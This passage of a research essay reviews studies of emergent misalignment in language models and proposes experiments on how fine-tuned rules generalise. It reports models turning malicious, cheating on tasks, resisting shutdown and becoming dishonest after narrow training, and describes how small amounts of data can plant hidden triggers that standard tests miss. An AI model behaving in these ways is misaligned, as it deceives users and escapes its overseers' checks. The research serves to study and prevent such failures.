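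Distance predicts harm less well for individual prompts than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances and reported the layer that worked best. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a prompt could also greatly change how harmful the answers were, but these changes barely correlated with changes in distance. A direction fitted to the harm scores of other prompts predicted them better.

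Li and colleagues argue that the pattern counts against the persona explanation. Models instructed to be evil were, on average, about equally harmful near the training data and far from it, as a general change of character should make them. In Olmo, however, the instructions produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65). The two explanations may also be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature most on prompts that resemble its examples.

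In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how the course of training, the model's prior tendencies and the data affect emergent misalignment. They first looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without the side effects. In most cases, models with a lower loss on the harmful training data were more misaligned elsewhere. For models trained on financial advice, changing the learning rate schedule did not produce one that had learned the data equally well and was much better behaved. Mukherjee and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about unsafe and flattering answers.

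The model's prior tendencies explained part of the variation. On the larger sets of questions, the correlation between a pretrained model's harmlessness scores and those of the misaligned versions was about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The model's activations from before the harmful fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50%. The harmful datasets did not all produce misalignment on the same questions, so the model alone did not determine the result.

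Fine-tuning moved a model's activations in similar directions on training and test prompts. The directions tended to be more similar when the prompts already overlapped in the original model. Zhang and colleagues also trained on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers readers rated worst caused more misalignment than those they rated best, but even the best-rated answers caused some. This makes it harder to attribute all the misalignment to harmful content.

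Training a model to stop refusing requests in one domain can also make it refuse less in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found this in two open models with about 7 billion weights, which they trained to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety. Removing refusals about safety had the larger effect on other domains, for example on requests involving bias. The effect tended to be greater between subjects that the models represented similarly in their early layers. Adding a small set of examples from the affected domains largely restored the refusals. This resembles the spread of refusals across languages in reverse, but it may not be the same phenomenon as emergent misalignment, because the models trained on insecure code mostly kept their refusals.

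### Overlapping features and the objection to superposition

Another explanation is that a network may represent "insecure code" and "harmful advice" with overlapping directions, so that strengthening one would also strengthen the other. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not quite at right angles. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) describes this hypothesis, called superposition, and notes that it would make single neurons respond to several independent features.

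A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two directions, each of length 1, and let the strength of a feature be the product of its direction with the residual stream h. The gradient of the first feature's strength, d₁ · h, with respect to h is d₁. If fine-tuning moves the stream a small distance η along this gradient, the second feature's strength changes by

(h + ηd₁) · d₂ − h · d₂ = η(d₁ · d₂).

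With a cosine similarity of 0.3, the second feature gains 30% as much as the first, although no training example involved it.

Minegishi and colleagues developed this idea in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Minegishi's group measured how similar the training data are to a harmful direction, and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes a model's output towards harm. The account could apply whether features overlap because they are related in meaning, as insecure code and bad advice are, or because the network had to fit unrelated features into too little space, but only the second case requires superposition.

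In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features together. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for it in 2019, when an image-recognition network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that this was a misreading, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons to recover the car.

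Cammarata also retrained the network with a better architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts to save space. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function and about 7% had two related functions.

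Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

The essay calls this a working hypothesis and does not discuss emergent misalignment. The percentages also depend on how one counts weak responses and what counts as a single job. If the hypothesis is right, accidental overlap is an unlikely cause of emergent misalignment, but overlap between related features remains possible. A neuron whose job had grown from careless code to careless advice would spread the effects of training on one to the other. Villains and sarcasm recur in GPT-4o and in the four models of Vetter and colleagues, which also suggests that the overlap is between related meanings, since accidental overlaps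 should differ from model to model.

### Harmless lessons that spread too far

The same kind of spread occurs when the training data contains no harmful content. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting models as taking on the persona of someone living in the 19th century. The examples fit the narrow rule "use old names for birds" and the broader rule "answer as if it were the 19th century" equally well.

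Harmless examples can also produce harmful behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceived ill intent in the answers. Unpopular tastes may also be more common among characters who say shocking things.

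To find out how common such side effects are, Ye and colleagues automated the search for them. Their system generated or selected small datasets that looked like ordinary fine-tuning data, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on each, and tested it for eight unwanted behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. It found 6,575 datasets that caused one of these behaviours, and many had the same effect on other models. Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted which behaviour a dataset would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same 64 datasets.

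The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary training data. But Ye and colleagues cite an example from practice. Anthropic reported that a dataset for teaching business skills had made one of its released models, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest.

### What keeps a lesson narrow

A trigger keeps misalignment narrow because the training data contain good behaviour whenever the trigger is absent, so a model that behaved badly everywhere would fit the data poorly. Dubiński and colleagues showed that an ordinary subject can become a trigger by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored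 on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully remove this hidden misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% harmful data, even though the standard test still detected no misalignment. The model may have learned to be misaligned only on certain prompts, which would explain why the test detected none.

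Developers can also supply the context on purpose through inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. It learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals when the instruction was to use capitals instead.

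The one-step formula suggests why this works, since the size of a step depends on the gap between an answer's current probability and 1. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction then reduces the gap from 0.99 to 0.05, so the first step towards Spanish is only about a twentieth as large. Training still pushes the model to learn capitals, but leaves it little to learn about Spanish.

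Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the instruction matters. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code but not flaws had no such effect. The researchers also taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. After this lesson, but not before it, the instruction "You are Alice" could prevent the model from learning to write in capitals in general.

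Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper on the same method, treats the effect of training in ordinary contexts as roughly proportional to its effect under the training prompt. If the prompt already produces the rewarded behaviour, training changes little under that prompt, so little carries over to ordinary contexts. In one test, training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as with ordinary training but hardly any briefer.

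Inoculation does not completely stop the model from learning the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, and so could harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Using training answers that came from the model itself or included written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The model appears to attach some of the behaviour to the instruction, which then acts partly as a trigger, as the toy refusal model attached part of its score to English.

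Some training prompts confine a lesson better than others, as in the goblin experiments. Zhao and colleagues propose that this is because a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that produces a similar persona also changes the default one, so the lesson spreads. To test this, they measured, before fine-tuning, how far the model's average activation under each prompt was from its average under the default prompt. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

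They also changed the distance directly by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. They then taught it new habits under that prompt. The narrowness score for agreeing with users' wrong solutions fell from 26.0 to 5.6, though the score for mentioning goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. When they instead trained the model to imitate other characters under the playful prompt, the prompt moved only part of the way towards the default, and the habit of agreeing spread to an intermediate degree.

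If the default persona carries lessons between contexts, protecting that persona should keep the lessons narrow. Zhao and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for changes to a reference persona. These models cheated on at most 0.2% of tasks under any prompt tested, compared with 42% to 55% for models trained without the penalty, and their accuracy still improved.

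## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one account. For example, if a model trained to refuse in English also refuses in Slovenian, training may have favoured a rule that applies in any language, changed a circuit that both languages use, or strengthened a direction the model already had. The five experiments below are new proposals for separating these possibilities, though some published studies come close to them.

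All five experiments can use the same harmless rule: if a question contains a person's name, the reply ends with that name in square brackets. The answer to "Where did Ana buy the lamp?" would end with "[Ana]", while a question without a name would get an ordinary answer. Training should include both kinds of question, and the test should use new names. If the model failed by adding brackets to every reply, that would suggest that training had made brackets more likely in general. The right name inside the brackets would mean that the model had copied something from the question.

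### A grid of held-out contexts

Four languages (English, Spanish, Slovenian and Hindi) and three formats (conversation, multiple choice and a table) combine into 12 cells. Experimenters would fine-tune copies of one model on the rule in 1, 2, 4 or 8 cells and test each copy in the rest. Every copy would receive 960 examples, so one trained in eight cells would see 120 from each. The most useful comparison is between copies trained in four cells of the same format and copies trained in four cells that cover all three formats.

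The numbers in this table are invented. They show what percentage of the time a model would put the right name in brackets in the cells left out of training, under the simplest version of each of the four accounts.

| Account | One cell taught: other languages, same format | One cell taught: other formats | Four cells, all in one format | Four cells, covering all formats | Eight cells, covering all formats |
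|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ignores whatever never varied | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| The rule needs a minimum number of contexts | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| Languages share a circuit, formats do not | 85 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Training strengthens an existing direction | 70 | 45 | 50 | 65 | 75 |

The two ways of choosing four cells should give the same result if only the number of contexts matters, but very different results if languages share a circuit and formats do not. An average over all cells would hide where the rule had spread. With one cell taught, the third row has three cells at 85% and eight at 10%, which average 30%, but a rule that had spread weakly to every cell could give the same average. In the last row, the model also sometimes adds brackets after questions without names as a side effect, especially in cells where it saw no examples of when to leave them out.

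Two accounts need extra tests. To test whether the model has a circuit that copies whatever name appears, experimenters could use names absent from the training data. If it has such a circuit, the rule should work as well for these names as for those in the training data, wherever it works at all. To test the account based on circuit efficiency, they could teach the rule in eight cells and then continue training in only one. If a narrower version of the rule needs smaller weights, the rule should gradually disappear from the other cells, as in ungrokking.

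The main confound is that some cells may benefit from almost any training. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) found that cells differed in this way in a larger grid of four benchmarks in 11 languages. They fine-tuned nine open models on one cell at a time and tested them on all the others. Spanish gained the most from training in other languages, and Hindi and Bengali gained much less. A fair test would therefore compare results on the same target cell after training on different source cells.

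Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training on the same benchmark in another language raised scores by 1.25 percentage points on average, about 62% of the gain from training on the target benchmark in the target language. Training on a different benchmark raised scores by about 0.8 points, whether or not the language was the same. In 7% to 11% of cases, depending on the kind of transfer, the score fell by at least a point. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so some of the gains may reflect better habits in answering test questions rather than a learned rule that generalised. The study also never trained on several combinations of benchmark and language together, so its results don't show how the number of training contexts affects transfer.

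Other studies varied the number of languages used for tuning. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that models tuned in two languages followed instructions in other languages better than models tuned in one, and that using three or four languages helped more. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) also reports that tuning in 11 languages worked better than tuning in English alone, but attributes most of the transfer to multilingual pretraining.

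*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) comes closest to testing how a harmless rule generalises. It trained a model, in Spanish only, to use the right language for the details it passes to software tools. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 39% to 57% in Italian and from 42% to 63% in French, but fell from 55% to 53% in Dutch. After reinforcement learning, it rose in all three, though only slightly in Dutch. Italian and French are more closely related to Spanish than Dutch is, so the results fit any account in which transfer weakens with distance from the training context.

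### Forecasts registered before training

If a rule generalises between contexts because they share circuits or have similar gradients, researchers should be able to examine the model before fine-tuning and predict where the rule will generalise. The 12 cells give 132 ordered pairs of different training and test cells. The model has no circuit for the bracket rule before fine-tuning, but researchers could state the rule in the prompt and find the circuit the model uses to follow it in each cell. They could also compute the gradient of the correct answer in each cell and compare the gradients by cosine similarity. They would publish the predicted rates and the criterion for success before training the models.

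If circuit overlap predicts generalisation, that would support the shared-circuit account. Under the existing-direction account, gradient similarity should predict generalisation, and do so nearly as well when computed for a single added vector. If training ignores whatever never varied, generalisation rates should be similar everywhere, leaving little to predict. If generalisation requires a minimum number of contexts, forecasts based on pairs of cells should fail once a model trains in several cells together.

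The main confound here is that fine-tuning changes models in ways unrelated to the lesson. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three open models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or power-seeking, using 50 examples each time. They recorded the change in 23 other traits, then compared ways of predicting these changes.

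| Predictor | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model for the trait in its system prompt | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The change in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

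The forecast in the third row does not use the trait being trained, yet it does better than a leading language model that reasoned about each pair. A forecast from circuits would have to beat that figure to be evidence about what the training taught. Hunter and colleagues also found side effects that few people would guess. For example, training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

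The last row is a problem for forecasts based only on circuit overlap or gradient similarity. Both measures are the same in either direction, so they predict equal transfer from A to B and from B to A. The one-step formula allows for a difference because the size of a step also depends on how much the model still has to learn in the training context, and a good forecast should include this term. After reinforcement learning, the two directions agreed fairly well (0.56), so the asymmetry may depend on the training method.

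Overlap has also failed as a predictor in a simpler setting. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on classifying opinions, answering questions and translating. When two tasks used many of the same components, training on one could make the other worse. Shared components may help a model apply a useful rule across contexts, but they may also cause tasks to interfere with each other. Measured overlap is also noisy, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task.

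Sun proposed a more refined measure, circuit stability, in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Each edge e of the network receives a score,

c(e) = average of (performance without e − normal performance),

so that every subtask has a complete list of edge scores instead of a circuit with a sharp boundary. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their lists. Stability is the average similarity over randomly chosen pairs of subtasks and, if there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest such average.

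Sun tested this on addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks that combined numbers of one to eight digits. Subtasks with similar edge scores formed about five families. Sums with the longer number first belonged to a different family from sums with the longer number second, although the order does not change the answer. In some cases, swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A second model, phi-1.5, evaluated logical expressions whose only words were "not", "true" and "false". Parentheses do not change the value of these expressions, but the model used different circuits when they were present, and its performance fell by 40%. In two larger models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised stability and accuracy on questions about sport.

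These results show that stability and generalisation are correlated, but not that one can be used to forecast the other, because Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same kinds of input in finished models. High stability also isn't always desirable, since a model should process an expression differently when parentheses change the answer. The measure also ignores whether two different circuits perform the same computation, as they did in the copying experiments of Makou and colleagues. Sun defends this by arguing that duplicate mechanisms make a model more complicated, and that simpler models should generalise better. A registered forecast could test that claim.

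Registering predictions matters because researchers' expectations in this area are often wrong. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of gains from better prompts, lists 18 predictions made before data collection. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, went further and left the runs from three random seeds unexamined for a later replication.

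### Disabling the circuit in both contexts

Suppose experimenters teach a model the rule in English conversation and it also follows the rule in Slovenian. They could identify the responsible components using only English prompts, disable them, and test both languages. The rule should fail in both languages if they share a circuit, but only in English if each has its own. If fine-tuning mainly added a common direction, restoring the original activations along that direction should remove the rule in both languages, perhaps more cleanly than disabling any set of components. With its copying heads disabled, the model should still add brackets but put the wrong name in them. These experiments wouldn't test claims about inductive bias, because a general rule could use either one circuit or several.

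The most likely source of error is general damage, since a model that has lost important components may fail at everything. Li and Subramani control for this with a random set of components from outside the circuit, equal in number and with the same mixture of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

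Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the intact model follows the rule 90% of the time in English and 80% in Slovenian. Removing the random set lowers these rates to 85% and 75%, while removing the circuit lowers them to 20% and 25%. Necessity is then 0.72 in English and 0.63 in Slovenian, which points to a shared circuit. If removing the circuit had lowered the Slovenian rate only to 72%, necessity there would be 0.04.

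The experimenters should disable the circuit for an unrelated task as a control, in addition to random components, because Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks could do as much harm as removing a task's own. They should also check that the model still answers ordinary Slovenian questions. Where possible, they should work with individual connections instead of whole components, because Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of selected components made a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections.

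Removing a direction requires a different control. Later layers may ignore a random direction, in which case removing it would do nothing. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between two of the original model's activations, taken at random positions in ordinary conversations, because the model is more likely to use such a direction.

Published experiments suggest that the outcome will rarely be all or nothing. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) covers 19 relations between words, grouped into four families. Interventions chosen for one relation worked much better than average on relations of the same subtype (+0.51), slightly better within the same family (+0.07) and slightly worse in other families (−0.05). *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that some neurons were active both with and without priming from another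 language. Deactivating these neurons reduced accuracy more than deactivating priming-specific or random ones. Neither experiment tested whether a model taught a new rule in one context would use it in another.

When results are graded, experimenters can easily find a layer and threshold that favour their own account. The appendix of *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) warns, "measure enough things and something will look like steering". The paper fixed the layers, method and pass marks for each model before computing any result on held-out data.

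### Blocking the shared route

To test whether a rule could have spread by another route, experimenters would block a circuit during training, because disabling it afterwards shows only what the finished model uses. They would teach the rule in English while freezing the components that English and Slovenian share, or while penalising changes along a shared direction. If the rule spreads only by the blocked route, the model should learn it in English but not apply it in Slovenian. If training favours a general rule whatever the route, the rule should reach Slovenian through other components. On the efficiency account, a blocked model that learns only a narrow rule should need larger weights than an unblocked one to reach the same English accuracy. The results would be largely uninformative if the model failed to learn the rule even in English.

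Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this with emergent misalignment. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on bad financial advice, and selected 20 features in layer 20 that could make the original model misaligned and, when reversed, repair the trained one. They then trained the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

L_total = L + λ × average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)².

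Here zₖ is the strength of feature k during training and zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. For features that weaken in misaligned models, the difference has the opposite sign.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers on unrelated questions were misaligned. A penalty of λ = 1,000 reduced the rate to 21%, and λ = 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same features also reduced misalignment in models trained on bad advice about other subjects or on insecure code. Averaged over six kinds of training data, a penalty of intermediate strength reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models' success at the narrow harmful task fell by only about 4%. This is strong evidence that misalignment spread to unrelated questions through these features, and that the features were not simply necessary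 for any bad answer.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, however, misalignment gradually returned, even when they froze all the layers after layer 20. Restoring layer 20's original activations while the model wrote its answer removed the misalignment, so the new route ran through that layer or earlier ones. A second search found more features there that could make the model misaligned, and blocking both sets kept the rate of misalignment lower. The model therefore had more than one route to misalignment, and the first was the easiest.

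A penalty can also reduce spread by weakening what the model learns in training, as the results of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest. Experimenters should therefore check that models trained with and without the penalty are equally accurate in the training context before comparing them in other contexts. They should also train control models with a penalty on random features. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, penalising random features, or features chosen only because they changed a lot, gave little or partial protection.

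### Pretraining with and without a shared concept

The previous designs start from models whose pretraining nobody controlled. A stronger test would train small models from scratch on two artificial languages with separate vocabularies. Both languages would include names. All the models would read the same sentences, but half would see each sentence next to its translation, and the other half would see it next to a random sentence in the other language. To check that the pairing had worked, the experimenters would train a classifier to recognise names from a model's activations in one language, then test it on the other. The classifier should work in both languages only for the first group. Finally, both groups would learn the bracket rule in one language from identical examples.

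If rules spread through representations that already exist, only the first group should apply the rule in the other language. An account based on the number of fine-tuning contexts predicts little transfer in either group. The min-degree account makes no clear prediction until the inputs are defined. If language is a marker separate from the rest of the sentence, the rule should spread in both groups. If each language has its own features for names, the account gives no reason to expect transfer. The main confound is that reading translations may make models better in general, so the groups should match in how well they predict each language and how well they learn the rule in the first one.

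Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, controlled pretraining in a similar way. In "The keys on the shelf are old", the verb agrees with its subject, "keys", rather than the nearest noun, "shelf". They trained small models first on one language and then on English, after removing the English sentences that could distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun. The first-language text contained such sentences for some models but not for others. During the English stage, they froze the transformer layers, so a rule learned from the first language could help only if the new word vectors worked with the existing circuits.

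When the first language was also English, the helpful sentences raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% (guessing gives 50%). With German first, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.5%. The gains from Russian and Japanese were about a point or less. The team then gave the two stages separate vocabularies, so that even "the" was a new token in the second stage. The gain from English to English fell to 0.8 points, but sharing 1,000 tokens was enough to restore it.

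A general rule in the network's layers is therefore not enough. New words also have to enter the residual stream in a form that the old circuit can use, which fits the shared subspaces that Song and colleagues proposed. The evidence is thin, though, because each model was trained on only 50 million tokens per language, with three runs per condition, and the only reliable gain on natural sentences was from English to English. The results may also differ if all of a model's layers continue training.

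A version that needs less compute would fine-tune the same model from successive pretraining checkpoints. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for character traits form early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and still steer the finished model. If narrow fine-tuning generalised just as widely from a checkpoint before such a direction had formed, the direction could not be the cause. But earlier checkpoints are also less capable overall, so this comparison would isolate the direction's effect less well than one between purpose-built groups.

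### Whether narrowly trained models are realistic

All five designs rely on narrow fine-tuning, which may distort the results. Minder and colleagues reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. From these traces alone, an AI agent identified the general subject of the training for 82% of the models.

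Minder and colleagues could still read the traces of narrow fine-tuning when they compared some of the fine-tuned models with the original base models, even though this comparison also includes the broad training that turned the base models into assistants. Training on a somewhat wider domain left a weaker trace. Because broad conversational training leaves hardly any, they warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones.

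Uniform data encourages a constant shift, so an experiment with only bracket examples could wrongly favour the existing-direction account. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while still teaching the model what it is meant to learn. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the original data.

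Each design should therefore have a second version with mixed data. The added text should contain no questions with names in the held-out cells, because ordinary Slovenian answers to such questions would teach the model that the rule does not apply in Slovenian. The experimenters should also check that the model still learns the rule in English.

### What would refute each account

The simplest form of the min-degree account already conflicts with the goblin experiments, but a weaker form may still fit their results. In that form, a strongly represented context keeps a larger share of the rule. Experimenters could test this by strengthening the features of the training context before training the network on the rule. If the rule spread as far as it does without the strengthening, the weaker form would be wrong.

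Testing the efficiency account requires measuring weights as well as behaviour. If a model taught in one cell learned a narrow rule with a smaller weight norm than the general rule needs, then under this account a model that had already learned the general rule should lose it during long further training in that cell. If it kept the general rule, efficiency would not explain which rule survives. The variety account claims that a network needs many contexts. That claim would fail if models taught in one cell did as well in the held-out cells as models taught in eight, with the same total number of examples. This comparison means little if both groups score near 0% or 100%.

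If the rule transferred to new languages but worked only for names from the training set, a circuit that works on variables could not be responsible for the transfer. Low overlap between circuits would not refute the shared-circuit account. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that even circuits with low overlap could repair each other's tasks in a Qwen model working with cyclic sequences such as months and musical notes. Better evidence against sharing would come from disabling the rule's English circuit and finding that the rule disappeared in English but survived in Slovenian. Experimenters would also have to show that their method detects a shared circuit in a network built to have one.

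The existing-direction account is the hardest to refute, because researchers can search for a suitable direction after any successful transfer and will often find one. The return of misalignment in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models is not evidence against it, because the features on the new route may also have existed before training. The clearest test is the controlled pretraining experiment. If models without a shared representation of names applied the rule in the other language just as well as models with one, a shared representation from pretraining could not explain the transfer.
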